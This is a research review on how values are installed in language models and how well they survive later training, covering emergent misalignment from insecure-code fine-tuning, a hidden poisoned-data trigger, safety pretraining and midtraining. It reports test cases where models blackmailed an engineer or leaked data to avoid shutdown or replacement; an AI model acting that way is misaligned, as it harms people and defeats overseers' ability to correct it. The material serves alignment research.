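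Early stopping worked much less well with reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and no stopping point avoided this while preserving 90 percent of what they had learned. This is partly because the test covers harm and safety, which bad medical advice affects directly, so the result is weaker evidence that misalignment spreads to unrelated values. Stopping early on insecure code may not remove the problem either. Under prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early version of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one, but the early DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than the version trained on secure code.

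These runs also allow a rough estimate of r. The researchers tested truthfulness separately, using questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods. Insecure code significantly worsened alignment in 7 runs, truthfulness in 13, and both in only 5. The study's percentages imply about 25 runs in total, so if the two kinds of failure were independent, three or four runs would have shown both. Allowing for the different failure rates, the correlation is about 0.24, which chance could easily produce in so few runs. The two traits therefore did not always fail together, at least under this kind of damage.

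### What a common character gains and loses

If a shared character lets bad training spread, it may do the same for good training. Evans expects that training a misaligned model to act ethically in one narrow area would improve its conduct elsewhere, but this is still a prediction. He also thinks a general push towards goodness might not be precise enough, because developers want one very particular kind of good character and need it to be extremely reliable, whereas almost any bad character is a failure.

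The arithmetic shows why both effects matter. Suppose again that two values each fail with probability 0.1.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both values hold | 81 percent | 85.5 percent |
| Exactly one fails | 18 percent | 9 percent |
| Both fail | 1 percent | 5.5 percent |

Correlation between the two values raises both the chance that neither fails and the chance that both do. If losing either value would be a disaster, a common character helps, because it lowers the chance of at least one failure from 19 to 14.5 percent. Anthropic's argument instead assumes that people can cope with one failure as long as the other commitment holds. Correlation is then harmful, because it replaces failures that people could have corrected with ones they may not be able to correct.

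A model with a strong common character may also lose more alignment when it is fine-tuned on bad data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment when fine-tuned on insecure code (r = −0.60, even after allowing for size). One possible reason is that their good behaviour depended more heavily on a single internal direction, but the researchers warn that these models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Even values that survive harmless fine-tuning better than refusals do, as in Tice and colleagues' models, can fail broadly after fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow domain.

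Values may also fail together only in particular circumstances, which makes r hard to measure. Evans's team trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with a few seafood recipes that contained an undisclosed poison. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question was about the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A standard safety test would probably have missed this, because few such tests include maritime questions. The researchers also tried to repair misaligned models with further training on good data. The repaired models passed ordinary tests, but the misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the original training data.

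A developer who wants each of two commitments to hold if the other fails could test them as geneticists would, by damaging one on purpose. For example, researchers could train a copy of the model to be dishonest and check how often it still accepts correction. If it resists correction no more often than the undamaged model, its acceptance of correction probably doesn't depend on its honesty. They would have to repeat the test with several kinds of damage and in the contexts where the damage occurred, since even training on insecure code and training on bad medical advice had different effects on the same models.

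## Installing values from the start of pretraining

Most safety training begins after a model has learned nearly everything it knows. Developers could instead put the values they want into the pretraining text, hoping that values learned this early will be hard to change later. This approach would rely on what biologists call canalization.

### Why early values might last

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) gives two reasons for starting early. One is that pretraining covers far more kinds of situation than post-training, so a model trained on a value in more contexts has more chances to learn when it applies. In the paper's experiment, 51.4 million pretraining documents carried a comment about values, while post-training consisted of 300,000 conversations.

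The other reason is that training seems to be path-dependent, meaning that later learning builds on what the model learned first, much as the ball in Waddington's landscape continues down the valley it has entered. Minder and colleagues also draw on the persona selection model, a theory that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training turns some mixture of them into the assistant. If no character in the pretraining text has the right values, post-training has to assemble one from fragments of others.

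There are also reasons to wait. What a model learns last may influence it most. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that very early safety training could interfere with learning basic language and leave the model with shallow rules of thumb.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to give two models the same material at different times and then perturb both.

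### Filtering, rewriting and tagging harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on web text that they had scored for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They had a language model rewrite moderately harmful documents to add context. For example, the caption of a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Documents with scores of 4 or 5 were turned into dialogues in which one speaker refuses a harmful request, and into educational articles about why such acts are wrong. They also inserted a special tag at random points in harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the tag with harm.

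Before any post-training, a model with ordinary pretraining had an attack success rate of 44 percent, compared with 11 percent for the safety-pretrained model. Ordinary safety training then brought both rates close to zero, so a test at that stage would not have shown the difference. The difference reappeared after fine-tuning on school mathematics, which raised the rate to 38.8 percent with ordinary pretraining but only to about 8 percent with the full safety recipe.

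To see which ingredients mattered, they added them one at a time and repeated the mathematics fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 percent |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8 percent |
| Safest documents and rewritten ones | 33.6 percent |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 percent |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0 percent |
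| The same, plus harmfulness tags | About 8 percent |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that never sees harmful material cannot learn how to respond to it.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects and found another problem with filtering. They classed stating that a drug causes heart failure as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects, but classed naming a drug when asked for one that causes heart failure as harmful. Small models whose training data contained only the harmless statements still learned to answer the harmful requests, presumably by reversing what they had read. After benign fine-tuning, they answered 43.2 percent of those requests. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect nearly eliminated the problem, but it also cut accuracy on harmless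 questions from about 73 to 54 percent.

Maini and colleagues also tested introducing the tags only in post-training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the attack success rate was about 30 percent, nearly four times the rate with tags in pretraining. But this model had ordinary pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten documents, the refusal dialogues and most of the tagged text. The difference could come from the amount and kind of data as easily as from its timing.

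### Varying the starting point

Sam and colleagues tested timing more directly, using the same ingredients in models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 600 billion tokens. One model received the safety data from the start of pretraining. Two others saw only safe documents for the first 20 percent and 60 percent of pretraining, respectively, and then received the safety data. A fourth saw only safe documents throughout.

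They tested each model with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam, a search procedure from the earlier study. SafeBeam tracks several continuations at once and discards the half most likely, by the model's estimate, to lead to the harmfulness tag. The best starting point depended on the stage of training and how the software picked tokens.

| Model tested | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
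|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 or 60 percent | 0 percent |
| After instruction and safety training | 20 or 60 percent | 0 percent |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20 percent, with 0 percent also doing well | 0 percent |

With ordinary sampling, starting at the beginning of pretraining was never clearly the best choice. Starting 60 percent of the way through was among the safest choices before the mathematics fine-tuning but not afterwards, as one would expect if what a model learns earlier lasts longer. SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to predict the tag, which probably improves with more training on tagged text. Consistent with this, a simple classifier separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when it used the internal activity of models that had seen the tags from the start.

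Sam and colleagues found an exception even with SafeBeam. Models starting at 20 or 60 percent resisted prompts that software had optimised to defeat refusal considerably better than the model starting at zero. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference to how well models resisted these prompts.

An earlier start also means more safety data. The three models trained with it for 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens. The earliest start did not do best in every comparison, so quantity can't be all that matters. But where it did do best, as in most of the SafeBeam tests, the effects of quantity and timing can't be separated. The error bars also seem to come from repeated sampling of a single model for each starting point, so small differences between models could be due to chance in training.

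Starting early did not appear to reduce ability. The model with the earliest start averaged 37.2 percent accuracy on seven standard tests, and the other models averaged between 35.6 and 36.7 percent.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Both of these studies measured compliance with harmful requests. Tice and colleagues instead tried to change how a model chooses when nobody has asked for anything harmful. They had language models write millions of documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, takes the aligned action and explains why it rejected the alternative. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and made up about 1 percent of the training text.

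In the base model, these documents cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent. The researchers had written them around the situations in those test questions, but the rate also fell from 40 to 6 percent on 1,503 questions that had no matching documents. Removing most text about AI from the training data lowered the rates less, to 31 and 22 percent respectively. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the aligned documents made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model with ordinary pretraining. The aligned documents also lowered average performance on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

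Tice and colleagues also added the documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra stage covering the last 1 percent of training before post-training. They did the same with documents about misaligned AI. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions that had matching documents. The percentages after post-training are for models without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

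| When the documents appeared | Aligned documents, base model | Aligned documents, after post-training | Misaligned documents, base model | Misaligned documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 9 | 13 | 51 | 27 |
| Midtraining only | 6 | 24 | 67 | 45 |
| Last 1 percent only | 1 | 15 | 74 | 46 |

In the base models, later documents had a larger effect, whether they raised or lowered the misalignment rate. Post-training then undid more of the late gains than of the early ones. The rate rose by about 4 points in models trained on aligned documents throughout, by 18 points in those given them only in midtraining, and by 14 in those given them only at the end. This looks like canalization if post-training counts as a perturbation. But the first group was trained on about ten times as many of these documents as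 the other two, and the group given them last still ended with a rate only 2 points higher than the first group's.

The results for the misaligned documents fit less well with the theory that early lessons are the hardest to remove. The model that read about misaligned AI throughout its training ended up with a lower misalignment rate than the model that never read the documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, which is close to Maini and colleagues' explanation for why filtering failed.

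The benefit of the aligned documents also survived the benign fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models showed none of the drift back towards pretraining behaviour that other researchers call elasticity. But the models that were pretrained differently didn't drift either, so the fine-tuning was evidently too mild, or too far from the subject of the test, to show whether values from pretraining are more robust than values from post-training.

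### A character that comments on what it reads

Minder and colleagues made a closer comparison by training the early and late groups on the same material. They began with a constitution of 35 articles on topics such as honesty, harm and the use of power. A language model read the first part of a web document and wrote a short first-person comment on it, citing any relevant articles. The researchers inserted the comment at that point in the document, after a marker that would later introduce the assistant's turns in conversation. They set up the training so that the model being trained could not use the comment when predicting the rest of the document.

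About 10 percent of documents received a comment. These included everything that a classifier had labelled harmful, plus a random sample of harmless text of equal total length. The classifier was overcautious. Another model rechecked 975 documents with the highest harm score and confirmed only 2.7 percent as severe, while judging 61 percent to be benign. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55 percent to the training text.

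The main experiment used models with 3 billion weights and 500 billion tokens of pretraining. The early group trained on the comments throughout pretraining. The late group trained on the same documents without comments, then on all the comments in a final stage. A third group trained on comments both throughout pretraining and in the final stage. Two comparison models trained without comments, and one of these did not learn from documents labelled harmful. All five then had the same post-training, on conversations in which the assistant expressed the values of the constitution.

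The match was close but imperfect. The late group's final stage took about 73,000 training steps, compared with about 25,000 for the ordinary ending it replaced, because each commented document filled a whole training window. The early group also kept receiving comments until the end of pretraining, just as the earliest groups in the other timing studies kept receiving their data. None of these experiments taught values early and then stopped for the rest of pretraining, which would be the best test of whether teaching them early is enough.

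### What the early group gained

To test whether the values carried over to new situations, Minder and colleagues used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers that someone fabricated trial results for a life-saving drug. It can report this, or hide it so that patients keep access to the drug. The score is the share of dilemmas in which the model prefers a risky option, such as deception. In a second test, the model had to pick which of four actions complied with an article of the constitution, without seeing the article.

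The researchers repeated the comparison at a smaller scale, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. The table shows the early group's lead over the late group.

| Test | Smaller scale | Larger scale |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in dilemmas | About 4 points | About 19 points |
| Hard questions on the constitution | About 7 points | About 14 points |
| All questions on the constitution | Ahead | Ahead by a similar amount |
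| Resisting harmful requests | Level or slightly behind | Level or slightly behind |

At the larger scale, the early group also scored about 18 points higher on the dilemmas than the model with ordinary pretraining, so the late group had gained nothing on them from learning the same comments. Models trained on the comments throughout ranked truthfulness and justice first, while all the others ranked learning and creativity first.

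The growth with scale is encouraging for using the method on large models, but it rests on two data points. The number of weights, the amount of text and the number of comments all increased together, and Minder and colleagues caution that their results come from one configuration and random seed. The models were also too small to discuss such dilemmas reliably, so the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the listed options. A model's preference between two written choices may differ from what it would do when acting on its own.

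The researchers had two AI reviewers check the 12,130 labels that marked actions in the dilemmas as risky, and only 42.8 percent were clearly correct. The reported scores use only dilemmas with correct labels, though the models ranked in the same order whichever set the researchers used.

Smaller experiments give some support to the argument about breadth. Models scored worse on the constitution test, and resisted harmful requests less well, when only the harmful documents or only the harmless ones carried comments. With third-person comments or plain summaries of the document, models scored close to ordinarily pretrained ones on the constitution test. Apparently, models had to be trained to speak as someone who held the values, as well as on text about them.

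All the groups with comments resisted harmful requests better than the comparison models, but here the late group did at least as well as the early one. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure to the comments strengthens the refusals a model learns in post-training. A developer who cares only about refusal could therefore wait until midtraining to add the comments.

### The need for matching post-training

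How well the early group's values carried over to the finished assistant depended on the answers used in post-training. When Minder and colleagues repeated post-training with the same prompts but the source datasets' original answers, which did not express the character from pretraining, most of the early group's special advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. Scores on the constitution and resistance to harmful requests depended much less on whether the answers matched that character. Using the same marker for the assistant in both phases made little difference, so the effect came from the content and style of the answers.

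Minder and colleagues call this persona binding. In their account, pretraining creates a character with the desired values, and post-training has to connect the assistant to that character. If the assistant in post-training talks like a different character, the model may never use the values it learned in pretraining.

They tested the connection by removing every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. A model with ordinary pretraining then never cited that article. The early group still cited such articles at 21 percent of its usual rate, averaged over five articles. Post-training had apparently given the assistant access to a character that already incorporated these articles.

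This weakens the comparison with canalization, because the values affected the assistant's choices only after a particular kind of later training. With that training, the early group kept its lead on both tests of values at every share of safety examples the researchers tried in post-training, from zero to 60 percent.

### Damaging refusal and values

Minder and colleagues then perturbed the finished models in two ways. They removed the refusal direction from the weights, and separately they replaced the chat format from post-training with a plain transcript of questions and answers. Either change destroyed most of the resistance to harmful requests in every group. The models with comments lost the most resistance, partly because they had started with the most.

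Values were more robust, and changing the format barely affected them. Removing the refusal direction weakened them somewhat, but the early group and the group trained on the comments twice remained the best aligned on both tests.

This supports the view that values and refusal are separate traits, but it is weaker evidence that the values lie deeper. The researchers chose the direction because it controlled refusal, so it is unsurprising that removing it harmed refusal more than values. A fairer comparison would also remove a direction that controls choices in dilemmas.

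Early training had a less consistent advantage when the team further trained each finished model on 60,000 examples from a chemistry dataset unrelated to safety. The attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the model, and early training gave no clear protection. Values also weakened in every group, though the early group stayed ahead. The chemistry training made the models worse at answering with a single letter, so the researchers had to change how they scored these tests.

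Mixing 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training into the chemistry data, an addition of 5 percent, kept the attack success rate at about 2 percent in every group and largely restored the value scores. This method, called replay, resembles the way natural selection preserves a backup gene, since both continue to penalize the loss of the trait. But replay works only if whoever retrains the model uses it, which a developer cannot ensure after publishing the weights.

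### Safety judgements between passages

Li and colleagues tried another way of putting safety into pretraining, which had the same limit. They split 100 billion tokens of web text into passages of about 100 words, inserted a brief label after each one judging it safe or unsafe, and ended the text after any unsafe passage. They wanted the model to check its own answers in the same way and stop when they became harmful.

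They compared two models with 1.7 billion weights, one that learned this habit in both pretraining and post-training and one that learned it only in post-training. The first recognised 91.2 percent of unsafe responses and the second 80.4 percent, although the first also raised slightly more false alarms. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the second model soon lost the habit, while the first kept it longer. These results favour early training, but the first model had also seen far more judgements. Models trained only in post-training also caught up quickly in recognising unsafe text as model size increased, up to 4 billion weights, the largest size tested. Minder and colleagues found a growing gap on dilemmas instead, so the benefit of an early start may depend on what the model has to learn.

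The strongest results assumed that the developer controlled the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues mixed in a few of the original post-training examples, another use of replay, and made each answer begin with a judgement. These measures lowered the attack success rate from 20.75 percent to zero after benign fine-tuning and from 79.5 to 7 percent after harmful fine-tuning.

### Passing pretrained safety to another model

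Because pretraining is expensive, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tested whether the safety a model acquires during pretraining could be transferred to another model. They used SafeLM as the teacher and an ordinarily pretrained model of the same size as the student. The student wrote its own responses to prompts from the safety data, and training moved its predictions at each token closer to the teacher's. The student also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve its other abilities.

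After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the average attack success rate was 0.8 percent for the teacher, 5.2 percent for the student and 14.2 percent for a similar model with only standard safety training. The method worked only when the student learned from its own responses. A student that learned from the teacher's responses did slightly worse than standard safety training, at 15.5 percent. Larger students from the Llama family gained less. The version with 8 billion weights had a rate of 11.9 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for standard safety training.

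The success of the transfer complicates the case for starting early. The student had ordinary pretraining but still acquired much of the teacher's resistance to benign fine-tuning. Whether safety lasts must therefore depend partly on what a model learns and how, not only on when.

The student is also the more practical choice because it averaged 48.2 percent on four tests of general ability, compared with 27.4 percent for SafeLM. Safety pretraining may not have caused the whole gap, since Maini and colleagues had found no comparable drop in ability when they compared models trained on raw and safety-enriched data.

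Shang and colleagues found that the student did no better than a model with standard safety training when unsafe answers made up a fifth or more of the fine-tuning data. At one fifth, attacks on the teacher still succeeded only 23.2 percent of the time. Early training may have given the teacher protection that later training could not copy, although a less capable model may also be slower to learn harmful answers.

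## How much later training undoes earlier value training

Several groups have measured how much of a model's early value training survives post-training and later fine-tuning. Their results range from almost all of it to almost none, depending largely on what the later training rewards.

### The elasticity theory

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to keep what they learned from larger datasets and lose what they learned from smaller ones, a property they called elasticity. Pretraining uses far more data than any later stage, so further training on other data should move a fine-tuned model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

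The theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If the model gives a token probability p, storing that token takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes 3. The compression rate γ of a dataset is its compressed length divided by its original length, and a lower rate means that the model predicts the dataset better. To compare different datasets, Ji and colleagues use a normalized rate:

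G = log M − γ

They represent each dataset as a branching tree of possible responses and cut the tree off at a depth that depends on the model's size. M is the number of endpoints that remain.

Let D₁ be a large dataset, such as the pretraining text, D₂ a much smaller one that teaches values, and D₃ a still smaller one that someone adds later. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. When k is very large and l is very small, the theorem gives

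dG₂/dl = Θ(k × dG₁/dl)

where Θ means "in proportion to, apart from a constant factor". As the new data grows, the rate for the values dataset changes about k times as fast as the rate for the pretraining text.

Suppose pretraining used a million documents and value training used a thousand, so that k is 1,000. If new data changes the rate for the pretraining text by 0.0001, it changes the rate for the value documents by about 0.1, ignoring the constant factor. With 100,000 value documents, k would be only 10, and the rate for the value documents would change by about 0.001. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the stiffer spring, which corresponds to the larger dataset, stretches less.

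The theorem supports the theory less than it appears to. The paper defines G so that a higher value means better compression, yet it interprets a rise in G as a loss of performance. The algebra therefore supports the ratio between the two changes but not the claim that both are losses. The proof also assumes that the probabilities in all the datasets follow the same heavy-tailed distribution. It treats the three datasets as a single mixture, so the order of training doesn't affect the result, whereas real models learn from them one after another.

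The evidence for a drift back towards pretraining came from experiments, mostly on models with fewer than 14 billion weights. In one, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets, saving a snapshot after each third of the data. They then trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones, and later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones. Training on earlier snapshots' answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in the closest one the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The loss could also have been lower because the earlier snapshots wrote more predictable text.

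In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples to write positive film reviews or give safe answers, then fine-tuned them on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the initial training started out better but deteriorated faster before the decline slowed. This resembles the finding in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that better-aligned models tended to lose more alignment. The best sign that pretraining played a part came from TinyLlama, a small model with public snapshots from throughout its pretraining. Snapshots trained on more text lost their fine-tuned behaviour faster.

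### Inertia and the correction of mistakes

Ji and colleagues also reversed the experiment, training models on negative reviews first and positive ones second, and saw the same pattern. Elasticity would therefore protect bad values as well as good ones. If a developer taught a mistaken value in pretraining and noticed only when testing the finished model, a correction based on a much smaller dataset might wear off, just as good fine-tuning does. Making values harder to change is only as desirable as the values themselves, which is a reason to include support for human correction among them.

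Pretraining can also teach bad behaviour that no developer intended. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, but in the test the model was an agent handling a company's email. The researchers concluded that the model was falling back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story, many of them probably learned from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related sabotage test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

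### Teaching reasons before behaviour

If a model's expectations from pretraining pull it back towards bad behaviour, developers can try to change those expectations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, then gave it ordinary conversation training. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories targeted the blackmail scenario.

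Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested how training a model on documents that explain preferences affects what it learns from later fine-tuning. In a toy example, they fine-tuned two Llama models with 8 billion weights on the same conversations, which expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before this, one model had trained on documents attributing the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents attributing them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

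The more serious test was similar to the one Claude 4 had failed. In it, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. Li and colleagues wrote a set of principles explaining, for example, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They midtrained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on documents about these principles, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that followed the principles but involved no tools.

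| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5 | Harmful actions, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68 percent | 54 percent |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48 percent | 14 percent |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5 percent | 7 percent |

Midtraining on 41 million tokens of documents also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed to match the results of fine-tuning alone by a factor of 10 to 60. For Qwen3, however, fine-tuning alone caught up when it used enough examples with written reasoning. Both methods then brought harmful actions close to zero, so the test was too easy to show whether midtraining still made a difference.

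Explanations seem to be an important part of the method. When Li and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 only a list of rules, it misinterpreted its safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20 percent of cases. Adding more detailed rules cut this to 12 percent, while explaining the values behind the rules cut it to 2 percent. Kutasov and colleagues found the same in ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an AI declined to misbehave, the rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the AI in the examples also reasoned about the ethics of its choice, and to about 1 percent when they instead used a set of just 3 million tokens in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma.

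Other groups have had less consistent results with midtraining. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what the models learned from the cheese conversations, as opposed to simply making the models more pro-American or more thrifty. For each trait T they calculated

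T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

which is positive if the two kinds of training together do more than the sum of their separate effects. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero.

In June 2026 a team at Google DeepMind reported that midtraining Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended traits had improved its behaviour on most tests. The team had worked for many weeks before getting a positive result. Its early models could name the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

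### When later training has the same aim

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. They trained one only on general conversation and coding data, mostly harmless, and trained the other three on the constitution documents first. Two of those three then received additional training on high-quality conversations, one on conversations about avoiding harm and the other on conversations about the model's values. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage after all four went through the same reinforcement learning. The researchers report that the documents and the high-quality conversations worked better together.

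But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. The experiment is good evidence that documents can add to safety training that has the same aim. It is much weaker evidence that their effect would survive training with a different aim, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

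### When later training is about something else

Most fine-tuning by outside companies has nothing to do with values. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied how well a value survives such training. They chose compassion for animals partly because ordinary safety training includes little about it. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on about 2,500 documents, such as research reports and policy memos, that associated concern for animals with good results. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both on unrelated instructions and tested them on 26 questions, such as how a city should relocate a colony of foxes.

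| Unrelated training examples | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 percent | 40.4 percent |
| 2,500 | 47.9 percent | 41.7 percent |
| 5,000 | 52.2 percent | 51.7 percent |

The advantage of the documents had disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison was uneven, since the first model had learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second from only 0.19 million. The gap closed partly because the first model lost about 25 points and partly because the second gained 11 from training that had nothing to do with animals, perhaps because it became better at answering questions in general.

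A different comparison suggests that the animal documents still had some effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one model on documents about animals and another on documents about building denser cities, then trained both on 5,000 unrelated examples. The model trained on animal documents scored 55.7 percent on the animal test, and the other scored 44.8 percent. The kind of later training also mattered, since in another of their experiments ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion, whereas reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not.

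In their study, the model trained on text about animals accepted changes to its abilities or its compassion less readily than the model trained on text about cities, and it deferred less to users. Brazilek and Tidmarsh take this as a sign that it would be harder to correct. In a separate comparison with an untreated base model, though, scores on a standard benchmark of willingness to accept correction were almost the same (0.367 and 0.365).

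OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers midtrained one version on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' published documents about well-behaved AI, and another on the matching documents about misbehaving AI. A third version skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, without any safety training.

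On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions finished in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. Whether the model had read about good or bad AI made little difference in most of the conversation tests. On a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the version that had read about bad AI did better. In tests where the models worked as agents, the three averages did not differ significantly.

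OpenAI tentatively suggests that reading about misbehaviour may make the misbehaviour easier for later training to correct, which resembles the explanation Tice and colleagues gave for a similar result. OpenAI adds that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents may have come too late in training. The difference on familiar questions remained after reinforcement learning, so the later training had not completely erased what the model learned from the documents. Part of the problem may be that the model never applied what it learned to situations unlike those in the documents.

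Baines and colleagues found clearer signs of erosion using "Python 4", a programming language they invented. They midtrained three models on documents describing its unusual rules, then fine-tuned them on up to 1,024 examples, most of them programs that demonstrated four of the rules and left out four others. The models' use of the omitted rules fell from 75 to 50 percent in the largest model, with 110 billion weights, and from 48 to 9 percent in the smallest, with 12 billion. The examples neither forbade nor rewarded these rules, and the decline resembles the decay of a spare gene that an organism never needs.

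### When a few examples point the other way

The main experiment by Baines and colleagues tested what happens when a little of the later data conflicts with the earlier lesson. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. In one version of the midtraining documents, the clerk follows a charter that never mentions cost. For example, the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year has priority. In another version, the clerk picks the cheapest crew to maximise profit. They trained a comparison model on unrelated text.

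The models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. Finally, the researchers tested them on cases where the two led to different choices. The table gives results for GLM-4.5-Air, the model with 110 billion weights. The first three rows show results after 190 million tokens of midtraining, and the last row shows results after a billion.

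| Midtraining documents | Followed the charter when all examples fitted both motives | Followed the charter when 164 examples favoured profit |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 37 percent | 5 percent |
| Profit | 5 percent | 0 percent |
| Charter | 90 percent | 13 percent |
| Charter, about five times as much | 89 percent | 17 percent |

Midtraining largely determined how the models interpreted ambiguous examples. But once 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit, the model trained on the charter usually chose the cheapest crew. Increasing midtraining to a billion tokens preserved only 4 more points of rule-following.

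Conversation tests did not reveal how much the 164 examples had changed the model's behaviour. Baines and colleagues compared the charter-trained model that had seen the examples with the one that had not. The two scored about the same on a quiz about the charter. They were also about equally likely to recite its rules when asked how they would choose a crew, and to say that they preferred following rules to maximising profit.

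The conflicting examples mattered more than their 2 percent share of the data suggests. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives, so every example that distinguished between them favoured profit. When the researchers instead used 164 examples favouring the charter, the effect was just as strong, and the comparison model's rule-following rose from 37 to 77 percent. The task was evidently easy to relearn from a few clear examples, which may not be true of broader values.

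Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment in a more realistic test with company email agents. They replaced some of the fine-tuning answers with answers that violated the principles. This time the remaining answers supported the principles, so with 2 percent replaced they outnumbered the conflicting ones by 49 to 1. Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions still rose from 6 to 31 percent. Without midtraining the rate was 65 percent, so the documents gave substantial but incomplete protection. With 20 percent replaced, the midtrained model was as bad as the original one. Qwen3 was more robust and reached that point only when the researchers replaced 80 percent.

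The method of later training mattered even without conflicting examples. Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a version of Gemma 4 to assign crews, again using cases where the two motives agreed. When the model answered without reasoning first, having read the charter raised its rule-following by only about 8 points over a model that had not read it. When it could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

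These experiments also have limits. The researchers trained most versions only once, and the trading world is much simpler than the situations that matter for safety. They also point out that AI companies may have better methods than those in public research.

### What a model remembers and what it does

These results suggest that the largest dataset doesn't always have the most influence on a model's behavior. The 164 examples reversed the model's choices, even though they were a tiny amount of data compared with the 190 million tokens about the charter.

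Elasticity can't explain why 164 examples favouring the charter pushed the comparison model away from its tendency to choose the cheapest crew. The same examples also cut the profit-trained model's rate of choosing that crew from 92 to 46 percent. Elasticity could still have helped the conflicting examples return the charter-trained model to its old tendency. The charter documents were a small dataset compared with pretraining, and pretraining may have favoured profit, since the comparison model chose the cheapest crew more often than the one the charter favoured.

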